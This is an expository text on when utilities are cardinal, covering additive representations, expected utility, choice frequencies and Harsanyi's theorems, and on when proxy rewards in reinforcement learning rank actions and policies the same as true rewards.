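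## What makes differences in utility meaningful

A ranking of single holidays doesn't fix the gaps between their utilities, but a ranking of richer objects, such as pairs of holidays or gambles between them, often does. Although this is still only a ranking, it fixes the gaps because we require the utility of a pair to be the sum of its parts' utilities, or the utility of a gamble to be the average of its outcomes' utilities, and few numberings of single holidays meet that requirement. If we can still choose only the zero and the unit, ratios of utility differences pass the invariance test and utility is cardinal.

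Four kinds of data can lead to cardinal utility: rankings of bundles, rankings of lotteries, frequencies of choice, and direct comparisons of differences.

### Bundles of independent goods

Suppose a person ranks bundles of apples, pears and cherries. A group of these goods is *independent* of the rest if her ranking of different amounts of the goods in that group, with the other goods held fixed, is the same whatever the fixed amounts are. For example, wine isn't independent of the main course for someone who prefers red with steak and white with fish.

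In *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu, 1960, reprinted 1983), Debreu proved that some utility function has the form f(apples) + g(pears) + h(cherries) if preferences are continuous, amounts can vary continuously, at least three goods matter, and every group of goods is independent of the rest. We can multiply all three functions by the same positive number and add a separate constant to each, but after any other change the sum no longer represents the same preferences.

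For the person who ranks bundles by √apples + √pears, we can use trades between the goods to compare differences in utility. She is indifferent between 1 kilo of apples and 1 of pears, and between 4 kilos of apples alone and 1 kilo of each. Going from 0 to 1 kilo of apples and going from 1 to 4 therefore each make up exactly for losing her only kilo of pears, so the two steps add equal utility. The fourth power of her utility function represents the same ranking but makes these steps unequal. We exclude it by requiring utility to be a sum of one function for each good.

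With only two goods, independence isn't enough. Suppose someone ranks bundles of x kilos of apples and y kilos of pears by x + y + x²y. More of either fruit is always better, so each is independent of the other.

| Bundles (apples, pears) | x + y + x²y |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 |
| (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3) | 3 |
| (1, 3) | 7 |
| (3, 1) | 13 |

If f(x) + g(y) represented this ranking, the first tie would mean that the first kilo of apples adds as much utility as the first kilo of pears, an amount we can call one step. Because (3, 0) and (0, 3) both tie with (1, 1), which would be two steps above (0, 0), going from 1 to 3 kilos of either fruit would also add one step. Then (3, 1) and (1, 3) would each be three steps above (0, 0), so they would tie. They don't tie in this ranking, so no sum of this form represents it.

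The six bundles other than (1, 1) form a hexagon around it, which fails to close on the side where the tie is missing. Debreu's proof uses a geometric theorem of Thomsen and Blaschke about when three families of curves can be redrawn as three families of parallel straight lines. Here the families are the lines of constant apples, the lines of constant pears and the indifference curves. They can be redrawn this way only if every such hexagon closes, which we have to assume separately when there are two goods.

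With a third good, it follows from independence. Suppose c kilos of cherries alone tie with 1 kilo of apples alone, and so also with 1 kilo of pears alone. Listing the amounts as (apples, pears, cherries), independence gives these ties:

- (3, 1, 0) ties with (3, 0, c), because we can swap a kilo of pears for the cherries whatever the amount of apples.
- (3, 0, c) ties with (0, 3, c), because (3, 0) and (0, 3) tie whatever the amount of cherries.
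- (0, 3, c) ties with (1, 3, 0), because we can swap the cherries for a kilo of apples whatever the amount of pears.

By transitivity, (3, 1, 0) ties with (1, 3, 0), and the hexagon closes.

Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, generalises Debreu's theorem but prefers the algebraic approach of Krantz and his co-authors. That approach assumes that suitable compensating amounts exist, like the c kilos of cherries above, rather than that the space is connected.

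### Lotteries

A lottery is a set of outcomes with stated probabilities. *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) shows why a ranking of outcomes may not settle a choice between lotteries. A congressman has introduced an education bill that denies money to school districts that practise racial discrimination. He likes the full bill best, the bill without the anti-discrimination clause second, and defeat least. The full bill has one chance in three of passing, and the weakened bill is practically certain to pass. If the three outcomes have values 2, 1 and 0, the weakened bill is worth 1 and the gamble on the full bill is worth only 2/3. He should gamble only if the difference in value between the full bill and the weakened bill is more than twice the difference between the weakened bill and defeat.

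John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1947 that a ranking of lotteries can measure such steps. The version in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) requires the ranking to be complete and transitive and to satisfy two further axioms:

- *Independence*: if we mix each of two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportions, their order doesn't change.
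- *Continuity*: if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then some mixture of p and r ties with q.

A ranking of lotteries satisfies all four axioms if and only if it orders them from highest to lowest expected utility for some assignment of utilities u to the outcomes. These utilities are unique up to a positive affine transformation, which replaces u by ku + m for some positive k and any m.

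Three outcomes are enough to see why. Let a be better than b and b better than c, and suppose that u and w rank all lotteries in the same way by expected value. Define

p = (u(b) − u(c)) / (u(a) − u(c)).

A lottery with probability p of a and 1 − p of c has expected utility u(b), so it ties with b. It must also tie with b under w, so w(b) = p·w(a) + (1 − p)·w(c). Some k and m make ku + m equal to w at a and at c, and k is positive because both functions rank a above c. At b, ku + m equals p·w(a) + (1 − p)·w(c), which is w(b), so w = ku + m for all three outcomes. Conversely, replacing u by ku + m changes every expected utility E to kE + m, which preserves the ranking.

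The number p is the lowest probability of the best outcome at which a person would accept the gamble over the middle outcome. For the cleaning robot, the true reward (1, 10, 11) gives p = 0.9 and the proxy (1, 2, 3) gives p = 0.5. The policy that left the flat spotless on three days in five gave the best outcome with probability 0.6, which lies between these values, so the two rewards ranked it differently.

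Davidson and colleagues defend the axioms by arguing that violating them can make rational choice impossible. Suppose a person ranks a, b, c and d in that order. She is indifferent between b and an even chance of a or c, and between c and an even chance of b or d. The axioms then imply that b is as good as a 2/3 chance of a and a 1/3 chance of d. But suppose she also says that b is as good as a 3/5 chance of a, with d otherwise. A 5/8 chance of a is better than a 3/5 chance and worse than a 2/3 chance, so it is both better and worse than b. This argument won't persuade someone who rejects independence, because deriving the 2/3 requires replacing c, inside a lottery, with a gamble that is as good as c.

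They also discuss a man who would rather pay for dinner than let his friend pay, but would most like to toss a coin for it. No average of two utilities exceeds both, so his preferences have no expected-utility representation unless we treat "paying after losing a toss" as a different outcome from "paying".

Another problem is that people may not believe the stated probabilities. Suppose a man is indifferent between keeping his money and a bet that wins 25 cents if he draws a spade and loses 5 cents otherwise. If he thinks the chance of a spade is one in four, the gain of 25 cents matters three times as much to him as the loss of 5 cents. If he thinks the chance is one in six, the gain matters five times as much. We can't tell which is true from his indifference alone.

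Frank Ramsey's 1926 solution uses an event that the person treats as equally likely to happen or not. For any two prizes, she is indifferent between a bet that gives her the first if the event happens and the second if it doesn't, and a bet with the prizes swapped. Baccelli and Mongin describe how Davidson, Suppes and Siegel looked for such an event in the 1950s. Their subjects seemed to prefer heads to tails, and odd numbers to even ones, so the experimenters used a die marked with the nonsense syllables ZEJ and ZOJ. They then measured utilities for bets of a few cents, but the data didn't settle whether the subjects maximised expected utility.

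Even-chance lotteries are enough in theory too, as Debreu (1959) showed in *Cardinal Utility for Even-chance Mixtures of Pairs of Sure Prospects*. Let [a, b] be an even chance of a or b. Besides continuity and a connected, separable set of outcomes, the main condition is a cancellation rule. If [a, e] is at least as good as [b, d], and [b, f] is at least as good as [c, e], then [a, f] must be at least as good as [c, d]. When we add the first two comparisons, b and e appear once on each side and cancel. Under these conditions, the utility of [a, b] is the average of u(a) and u(b), and u is again unique up to a positive affine transformation.

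### Lotteries without continuity

A patient who gives survival absolute priority over comfort violates continuity. She prefers a comfortable recovery to an uncomfortable one, and either to death. But she prefers a certain uncomfortable recovery to a comfortable one mixed with any positive chance of death, so no mixture of comfortable recovery and death is exactly as good for her as the uncomfortable recovery.

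Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that if we drop continuity but keep the other axioms, each outcome has a list of utilities instead of a single one. We average each component separately, then compare the averages lexicographically. For the patient, death could have utilities (0, 0), an uncomfortable recovery (1, 0) and a comfortable one (1, 1). The average of the first component in a lottery is then her chance of survival.

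With finitely many components, we can change the utility numbers in more ways than before without changing the ranking. We can multiply each component by its own positive number, add a constant to it, and add any multiple of the components before it. For example, adding 100 times the first component to the second turns (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) into (0, 0), (1, 100) and (1, 101). The patient's ranking stays the same because she uses the second component only when the chances of survival are equal. Differences in comfort between two ways of surviving therefore remain comparable, but the difference in the second component between surviving and dying has no meaning.

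Shakerinava and colleagues apply Hausner's theorem to reinforcement learning, where one outcome may be so unsafe that any chance of it outweighs every other consideration. They show that with an additional axiom about such outcomes, a utility with two components is enough.

### Frequencies of choice

People sometimes choose differently when they face the same options again. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, use this inconsistency to measure utility. Let P(a, b) be the probability that a person chooses a when she has to choose between a and b. They look for utilities such that

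P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d).

Let P(a, b) be the probability of choosing a over b. Utilities represent these probabilities if P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d). The central axiom, the *quadruple condition*, is that if P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d), then P(a, c) ≥ P(b, d). It holds whenever such utilities exist, because u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) rearranges to u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d). Debreu proved a converse in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). Suppose the quadruple condition holds and choice probabilities vary continuously, in the sense that for any q between P(a, b) and P(a, d), some alternative c has P(a, c) = q. Then such utilities exist and are unique up to a positive affine transformation. The Bradley–Terry model also specifies the exact function that relates utility differences to choice probabilities.

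The quadruple condition makes a strong assumption about error, namely that how often someone makes the less usual choice depends only on the difference in utility. Suppose that Savage's boy chooses the pony and the plain bicycle equally often. The condition implies that he chooses the fancy bicycle over each of them equally often. But he would probably take the fancy bicycle over the plain one almost every time, because it is the same bicycle with extras, and still hesitate between it and the pony. So choice probabilities also depend on how easy the options are to compare.

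Davidson and Marschak also assume that no one always picks the same option from a given pair. Without this assumption, a person who always takes 6 cents over 5, and always takes a large sum over nothing, would have equal utility differences in both cases, because both choices have probability 1. They suggest leaving out choices made with certainty, but point out that this would require changing the axioms, which they don't attempt.

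### Direct comparison of differences

Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, take comparisons of differences as their starting data. Besides ranking the alternatives, a person judges for any two pairs whether the difference in preference within one is no greater than within the other. Of their eleven axioms, three do most of the work:

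- Any two alternatives have a midpoint, an alternative that differs equally from both.
- If each of two adjacent differences is no greater than the corresponding one of two others, their combined difference is no greater either.
- No difference is infinitely larger than another, unless the smaller one is zero.

To construct the utilities, we can give camping 0 and Kyoto 1. The holiday midway between them gets 1/2, the next midpoints get 1/4 and 3/4, and so on. By repeated halving, we can measure every other difference as closely as we like. We compare absolute differences, |u(x) − u(y)| with |u(z) − u(w)|, and u is unique up to a positive affine transformation. A finite set of alternatives that don't all tie can't contain all these midpoints, so the household appliances in their example could never fully satisfy the axioms. *On the notion of measurable utility* (Caldini, 2022) gives a version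 for connected separable spaces and relates it to definitions that Frisch gave in 1926 and Shapley in 1975.

Suppes and Winet credit Donald Davidson with noticing that the housewife who trades appliances is really choosing between pairs of appliances. As with the traveller's vouchers, her trades measure utility differences only if the value of one item doesn't depend on the other. If both trades would leave her worse off, someone also has to force her to make one. Baccelli and Mongin consider such forced choices less reliable evidence than choices between improvements.

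For the traveller, each kind of data could support the claim that going from camping to Lisbon is a bigger improvement than going from Lisbon to Kyoto, but each needs a different assumption:

| Data | Evidence that the first step is bigger | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Bundles | She prefers two weeks in Lisbon to one week camping and one in Kyoto | One week's value doesn't depend on the other week |
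| Lotteries | She prefers Lisbon to an even chance of camping or Kyoto | Risk itself has no value to her |
| Choice frequencies | She chooses Lisbon over camping more often than Kyoto over Lisbon | Error depends only on the difference in utility |
| Direct comparison | She says that the first step is bigger | She can judge such differences consistently |

### Do these numbers measure strength of preference?

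Expected utility theory doesn't show that utility differences measure how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another. We can apply any strictly increasing transformation to the utilities of outcomes and still rank every lottery correctly if we also change the formula that combines those utilities.

Suppose camping, Lisbon and Kyoto have utilities 0, 2 and 3, and the traveller maximises expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. We can replace each utility u by 2ᵘ, which gives 1, 4 and 8, and replace the weighted average by a weighted geometric mean, which raises each number to the power of its probability and multiplies the results. An even chance of camping or Kyoto then gets √(1 × 8), or about 2.83, which is less than Lisbon's 4. Under the original method it gets 1.5, which is less than Lisbon's 2. The two methods rank all lotteries the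 same way, because the geometric mean is always 2 raised to the expected utility. But the step from camping to Lisbon is larger than the step from Lisbon to Kyoto in the original numbers, and smaller in the new ones.

Averages are more convenient than geometric means, but that doesn't make them a better measure of feeling. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves wrote that they had practically defined utility as the thing whose expectation one may calculate.

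Two travellers can also make the same choices for different reasons. One gets satisfaction of 0, 1 and 2 from camping, Lisbon and Kyoto, and dislikes risk enough to maximise the expected square root of satisfaction. The other gets 0, 1 and √2 and maximises expected satisfaction. They make the same choices between lotteries, but only the first gains as much satisfaction from going to Kyoto instead of Lisbon as from going to Lisbon instead of camping.

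The case for interpreting utility differences as strength of preference would be better if a person's lottery choices, trades and direct judgements all gave the same ratios of differences. None of the theorems guarantees this, because each concerns a different set of data.

### The dispute over Harsanyi's theorems

Whether these utilities measure anything beyond choices matters for utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total well-being. In the 1950s John Harsanyi gave two arguments for utilitarianism based on expected utility. In his Impartial Observer Theorem, an observer imagines having an equal chance of being anyone in society. In his Aggregation Theorem, the individuals and a moral observer all have von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences, and the observer respects unanimity. The observer's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant.

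The weighted sum follows from how the individuals and the observer rank lotteries. If two lotteries give every individual the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so the observer must be too. The observer's expected utility therefore depends only on the individuals' expected utilities. This dependence has to be linear because expected utilities are averages over outcomes. A strong enough unanimity condition also makes the weights positive. The weights alone don't let us compare utilities between people, because doubling one person's utilities and halving her weight leaves the sum unchanged.

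Amartya Sen accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it supported utilitarianism. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) quote his remark that the second theorem, on aggregation, is "primarily a representation theorem". John Weymark later formalised the criticism. *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (Weymark, 2005) summarises it as the objection that von Neumann–Morgenstern theory is ordinal, but Harsanyi's conclusion needs cardinal utility.

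Suppose the observer gives Anna and Ben equal weight, and each person's well-being is really 2ᵘ, where u is their von Neumann–Morgenstern utility:

| Outcome | Utilities of Anna and Ben | Sum of utilities | Well-being of Anna and Ben | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 0 and 3 | 3 | 1 and 8 | 9 |
| Equal | 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 and 4 | 8 |

The observer chooses the equal outcome and satisfies all of Harsanyi's conditions, but a utilitarian would choose the unequal one. Harsanyi's theorem leads to utilitarianism only if we also assume that well-being equals u, up to the choice of zero and unit.

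John Broome and Mathias Risse replied using the theory of measurement. Weymark grants that they identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he finds their proposal inadequate as a normative defence. Mongin (1994) also replies to part of Sen's criticism, by restating the Aggregation Theorem for rules that must work across many possible sets of individual utilities, which makes the theorem easier to compare with standard characterisations of utilitarianism.

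Greaves offers a more radical defence in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. She denies that "well-being" has precise quantitative content independently of von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. The objection assumes that it does, because it asks whether amounts of well-being equal u or 2ᵘ. If Greaves is right, the example of Anna and Ben doesn't describe a real possibility until someone explains what makes 8, rather than 3, the amount of Ben's well-being.

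This is a good reply to a critic who relies only on rankings and choices between lotteries. It is less convincing if people can compare differences in well-being directly. If Anna and Ben consistently judged that going from a utility of 2 to 3 was a bigger improvement than going from 0 to 2, their judgements would count against using u as the measure of well-being, even if they didn't establish that 2ᵘ is the right measure.

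Mongin and Pivato (2016) emphasise a different problem, which doesn't depend on what well-being is. Neither of Harsanyi's theorems extends well to Savage's theory, in which people form their own probabilities. Anna and Ben might both favour a risky project only because each expects to be the one who profits. An observer with a single set of probabilities may then have no good reason to respect their unanimity.

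## When a rank-preserving proxy picks the same action

Suppose a delivery robot can lose a parcel, deliver it late or deliver it on time. These outcomes are worth 0, 6 and 10 to the company that owns the robot. The robot maximises tips, which are 0, 2 and 10 for the same outcomes. Tips are a proxy that ranks single deliveries correctly.

If the robot has one parcel and knows what each route leads to, maximising tips is as good as maximising true value. In general, let u be the true utility and let the proxy be f(u), where f is strictly increasing. An alternative x is best in a menu if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every y in the menu. This holds exactly when f(u(x)) ≥ f(u(y)) for every y, so the proxy and the true utility have the same best alternatives in every menu. As *A Rational Decision Maker with Ordinal Utility under Uncertainty* (2009) observes, someone who maximises utility under certainty needn't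 say whether the utility is ordinal or cardinal.

Conversely, if the proxy and the true utility have the same best alternatives in every two-item menu, they rank every pair the same way. This is because x is among the best in the menu {x, y} exactly when it is at least as good as y.

For a single fixed menu, a proxy only has to match the best alternatives, not the whole ranking. A proxy that assigns 10 to a parcel delivered on time, 5 to a lost one and 0 to a late one still makes the robot deliver on time whenever it can. But if a closed road makes that impossible, the robot will lose the parcel rather than deliver it late.

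### Merged and split ties

A proxy merges two alternatives if it gives them equal numbers even though their true values differ. Suppose the robot's proxy assigns 1 to any delivery and 0 to a lost parcel. On-time and late delivery then tie for the highest score, so maximizing the proxy doesn't ensure that the robot delivers on time.

Designers of game-playing programs have merged rewards in this way, clipping every reward to between −1 and 1 to keep training stable. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a bowling game with a single throw, scored by the number of pins hit. After clipping, hitting one pin earns as much as hitting all ten, so any policy that always hits at least one pin is optimal. *Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) cites clipping as a reason for worse play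 in Ms. Pac-Man, where a dot worth 10 points and a cherry worth 100 both become 1.

A proxy can also break a tie. Suppose customers tip slightly more if the robot comes to the front door, and the company doesn't care which door it uses. The robot will always choose the front door when both are possible. The company is no worse off, because every option that is best by the proxy is still truly best.

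### Choosing among combinations

The robot often has to choose between routes with uncertain results or plan for several parcels at once. Suppose a parcel always arrives late by the main road, while a shortcut gives it a 50% chance of arriving on time and a 50% chance of being lost. The table also compares two plans for a pair of parcels.

| Option | True value | Tips |
|---|---|---|
| Main road: late for certain | 6 | 2 |
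| Shortcut: even chance of on time or lost | 5 | 5 |
| Two parcels late | 12 | 4 |
| One parcel on time, one lost | 10 | 10 |

The main road is better than the shortcut in true value, and two late parcels are better than one on time and one lost, but ranking by tips reverses both comparisons.

The gaps between the numbers cause both reversals, as they did with the cleaning robot's two policies. Tips rank single deliveries correctly, but the delivery robot chooses among combinations of deliveries, either weighted by probabilities or added together. The result for menus still applies if the alternatives are whole options, such as routes with all their possible outcomes.

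Planning usually involves both probabilities and sums. In *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards*, Weng (2011) gives an example in which an agent can collect a small reward at every step or take a big one. After each big reward, it has an even chance of spending the next step in a state with no reward before returning to the start. Each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's.

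The steps have weights 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which add up to 2, so always taking the small reward is worth twice that reward. If the agent always takes the big reward instead, let W be the expected total weight of the steps on which it receives it. It receives one now, then starts again one or two steps later, with equal chances. So W = 1 + ½(W/2 + W/4), which gives W = 1.6. The agent should therefore take the small reward only if it is worth more than 0.8 of the big one. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, always taking the small reward is worth 2 and always taking the big one is worth 3.2. With rewards of 0, 9 and 10, the values are 18 and 16. The two sets of rewards have the same order but lead to different best policies.

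*Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes* (Weng, 2012) shows that if there are only two reward values, their order is enough to determine the best policy, because we can turn any pair of values into any other pair in the same order by rescaling and adding a constant. But adding a constant is sure to leave the best policy unchanged only if all policies run for the same number of steps. For example, an agent that can stop will stop at once if the rewards per step are −2 and −1, but if we add 3 to each, it will keep going as long as it can.

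Pohlen and colleagues compress total rewards with a strictly increasing function h instead of clipping individual rewards. At each step, their method undoes the compression of the estimated future total, adds the new reward and compresses the sum. They prove that this doesn't change the best actions if each action has only one possible result. Each policy then leads to a single total, and h keeps those totals in the same order. If results are uncertain, the method averages compressed totals, which can change the best action.

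### What the ranking of parts still settles

Some choices between lotteries are the same under every numbering that preserves the order of the outcomes. One lottery stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, its chance of a result at least that good is at least as high as the other's. The dominance is strict if its chance is higher for at least one outcome.

Let a be the chance that a parcel arrives at all and b the chance that it arrives on time. The expected true value is 6a + 4b, because arriving at all adds 6 and arriving on time adds another 4. Expected tips are 2a + 8b. Any other numbering in the same order also gives a and b positive weights, plus a constant that is the same for every route. Dominance is therefore enough, because a route with higher a and higher b has a higher expected value under every such numbering. For example, a route with a = 0.8 and b = 0.3 is better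 than one with a = 0.7 and b = 0.2, by 6 to 5 in expected true value and by 4 to 3 in expected tips.

If neither route dominates the other, one has the higher a and the other the higher b. We can then rank either route first by giving enough weight to the chance that is higher for that route. The main road has a = 1 and b = 0, and the shortcut has a = b = 0.5, so the ranking of single deliveries doesn't determine which route is better.

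The same reasoning works for plans with equal numbers of parcels if we replace the chances with counts. Weng uses a similar condition for policies, based on the expected number of rewards at or above each level, but notes that policies often can't be compared this way. A robot that maximises tips will at least never choose an option that another available option strictly dominates.

We can also predict the direction of some errors from the shape of the proxy. Tips are a convex transformation of true value, since they rise by 2 over the first 6 units and by 8 over the next 4. Suppose a gamble is at least as good as a sure outcome by true value u. Then it is also at least as good by any convex, strictly increasing proxy f(u). By convexity, the average of f(u) over the gamble is at least f of the average of u, which is at least f of the sure outcome's value because f is increasing. So when tips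 lead the robot to the wrong choice between a gamble and a sure outcome, it has always chosen the gamble. With a concave, strictly increasing proxy, the wrong choice is always the sure outcome.

This also works for two gambles if one is riskier than the other by the definition in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Manski, 1986). Under that definition, there is some utility level such that the riskier gamble is at least as likely to end at or below any lower level, and at least as likely to end above any higher level.

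Manski also notes that if one utility function is convex relative to another in some places and concave in others, neither leads to more risk-taking in every choice. The function used by Pohlen and colleagues has this shape. For a positive total z, h(z) = √(z + 1) − 1 + 0.01z, and h(−z) = −h(z). A gain of 35 becomes 5.35, while an even chance of 100 or nothing averages about 5.02, so an agent that maximises the average of h takes the sure 35 even though the gamble averages 50. For losses, it prefers an even chance of losing 100 or nothing to a sure loss of 35, although the gamble loses more on average.

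### Choosing by a quantile

Another approach replaces the average with a decision rule that uses only the order of the outcomes. Manski proposes maximising a quantile of utility, such as the median. For α between 0 and 1, the α-quantile of a lottery is the smallest utility t for which the chance of getting t or less is at least α. The median is the 0.5-quantile.

As with the median of three holidays, a strictly increasing transformation doesn't change which outcome is at the α-quantile. For the shortcut, that outcome is a lost parcel if α is 0.5 or less and an on-time delivery if α is higher. So a robot that maximises the median takes the main road, and one that maximises the 0.6-quantile takes the shortcut, whether we rank outcomes by true value or by tips.

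The choice of α now determines how risk is treated, as the gaps between utilities did before. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, describes α as a measure of how much downside risk a person will tolerate. At the lowest α, the person judges each option by its worst possible outcome, and at the highest, by its best. Rostek also reports a theorem of Chambers that quantiles are essentially the only rules that depend on order alone and never violate stochastic dominance. Manski's other proposal, to maximise the chance of doing better than some fixed outcome, is also unaffected by relabelling, provided the threshold is relabelled too.

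A robot can make the same choice with both sets of numbers and still choose wrongly. Suppose another shortcut delivers on time with probability 0.55 and loses the parcel otherwise. Its median outcome is an on-time delivery, so a median-maximising robot prefers it to the main road under both sets of numbers. But its expected true value is 5.5, against 6 for the main road, so if the company cares about the average, the robot chooses the wrong route even when it uses the true values.

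The rule also ignores how good or bad the outcomes on either side of the quantile are. A route that loses 40% of parcels and delivers the rest late has the same median as one that delivers every parcel late, so the rule ranks them equally even though the second strictly dominates the first. Manski suggests breaking such ties with a sequence of further quantiles. Rostek warns against using the rule where the spread of outcomes matters.

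A more serious problem arises when the robot plans ahead. The table adapts an example from Weng. A coin toss first decides which of two jobs the robot gets. It can do one job by plan A or plan B. The other has a 60% chance of a lost parcel and a 40% chance of a late one.

| Plan | Lost | Late | On time | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, once it has the job | 48% | 0% | 52% | On time |
| B, once it has the job | 38% | 62% | 0% | Late |
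| A, before the toss | 54% | 20% | 26% | Lost |
| B, before the toss | 49% | 51% | 0% | Late |

Before the toss, the robot should plan to use B, but if it then gets the job, it should switch to A. The independence axiom rules out this switch for expected utility.

Quantiles also don't help if the robot adds up the numbers before taking the quantile. Two late parcels have a guaranteed total of 12 in true value and 4 in tips, and every quantile of a guaranteed total is that total. Weng avoids this by pooling the rewards from all the steps and taking a quantile of the pool. He proves that, for any given starting state, there is an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state. But as the coin toss shows, the best policy can depend on where the agent starts.

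### Rewards measured against a reference

Weng's other rule is for designers who can rank the rewards but don't know what numbers to give them. His example is a robot crossing hostile ground, where each area is safe, mildly dangerous, dangerous or very dangerous. The designer chooses a reference, such as the mix of risk levels on a path she considers acceptable. The later version of the rule maximises the chance that a reward drawn at random from the robot's mix is at least as good as one drawn at random from the reference.

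This reintroduces numbers, because each reward's value is the share of the reference that is no better than it. For the parcels, a reference of 60% late and 40% on time gives values of 0, 0.6 and 1, which are the true values divided by 10. A reference of 20% late and 80% on time gives the tips divided by 10. Weng acknowledges that his approach replaces the difficulty of choosing numbers with the difficulty of choosing a reference.

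A reference may still be easier to justify than arbitrary numbers, especially if the new policy is meant to beat one already in use. But it may not reproduce the true gaps in value between outcomes. Suppose the company uses its current record of 10% lost, 20% late and 70% on time. Lost, late and on time then score 0.1, 0.3 and 1, so the shortcut averages 0.55 and the main road 0.3. The robot will take the shortcut, although the main road has the higher expected true value.

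We might try to do without a reference by comparing policies directly and preferring whichever is more likely to give the better reward. Weng shows that this can produce cycles. Suppose there are five grades of delivery, with grade 1 the best:

- Service X gives grade 2 with probability 0.51 and grade 5 otherwise.
- Service Y always gives grade 3.
- Service Z gives grade 1 with probability 0.49 and grade 4 otherwise.

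X beats Y with probability 0.51, Y beats Z with probability 0.51, and Z beats X with probability about 0.74. No utility function for the three services can represent these preferences.

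## When two reward functions rank all policies alike

The delivery robot can take the wrong route even if its proxy ranks single deliveries correctly, but not if the proxy ranks whole policies correctly. In the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, an exact test determines whether two reward functions rank all policies alike.

Such a process has states, actions and starting probabilities, and for each state and action it gives the probability of every possible next state. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward R(s, a, s′) for a step can depend on the state s, the action a and the next state s′. Each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous one's, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1. The value J(π) of a policy π is the expected value of its discounted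 return R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + ..., where Rₜ is the reward at step t.

Suppose a cleaning robot is in either the kitchen or the bathroom, and at each step chooses whether to stay or switch rooms. It starts in each room with probability 1/2, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) study this process in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, with the rooms numbered 0 and 1. Let the true reward be 0 for staying in the kitchen, 4 for moving from the kitchen to the bathroom, 2 for moving back, and 2 for staying in the bathroom.

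### Visit counts

A policy's visit count for a state and action is the expected number of times it takes that action in that state, with later steps discounted. A visit at the first step counts 1, at the second 1/2, at the third 1/4 and so on, so each policy's counts add up to 2.

If the robot always chooses the kitchen, then at the first step it is equally likely to stay in the kitchen or to move there from the bathroom, so each has a count of 1/2. From then on it stays in the kitchen, and the later steps have a total weight of 1. The counts are therefore 3/2 for staying in the kitchen and 1/2 for moving there. The table gives the counts for all four policies that don't randomise.

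| Policy | Stay in kitchen | Kitchen to bathroom | Bathroom to kitchen | Stay in bathroom | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always kitchen | 3/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Always stay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Always bathroom | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 3/2 | 5 |
| Always switch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

We get a policy's value by multiplying each visit count by its reward and adding the results. The policy that always chooses the bathroom has value 1/2 × 4 + 3/2 × 2 = 5. If the reward depends on the next state, we first average it over the possible next states. Value is therefore linear in the visit counts, just as expected utility is linear in probabilities.

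### Three changes that keep the ranking

Two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when we can turn one into the other by positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution over next states. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, take this theorem from a paper they published in 2023. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that every state is reachable.

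*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number, which multiplies every policy's value by that number.

*Potential shaping* assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for going from s to s′. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced it in 1999 and proved that it never changes which policies are optimal. When the robot enters a state, it gains γ times that state's potential. At the next step it loses the whole potential, but that step's reward is discounted by a further factor of γ, so the two cancel. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and no policy can affect that. Shaping therefore subtracts the average potential of the starting states from every policy's value.

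In the example, if the kitchen has potential 0 and the bathroom 4, moving to the bathroom adds 2 to the reward, moving back subtracts 4, and staying in the bathroom subtracts a net 2. The rewards change from 0, 4, 2, 2 to 0, 6, −2, 0, and every value falls by 2.

The table below also shows a third reward function, which replaces both rewards of 2 with 3. The extra policy, "mostly kitchen", always leaves the bathroom but leaves the kitchen only with probability 2/11. Its visit counts, in the same order as before, are 9/8, 1/4, 5/8 and 0.

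| Policy | Original (0, 4, 2, 2) | Shaped (0, 6, −2, 0) | Raised (0, 4, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always kitchen | 1 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Always stay | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Mostly kitchen | 2.25 | 0.25 | 2.875 |
| Always bathroom | 5 | 3 | 6.5 |
| Always switch | 6 | 4 | 7 |

The raised reward keeps the original order of the four steps and of the four policies that don't randomise. But it ranks "always stay" above "mostly kitchen", and the original does the opposite. The shaped reward keeps the ranking of all policies even though it changes the order of the steps. Moving from the bathroom to the kitchen earns less than staying in the kitchen under the shaped reward, but more under the original. So ranking single steps correctly is neither sufficient nor necessary for ranking policies correctly.

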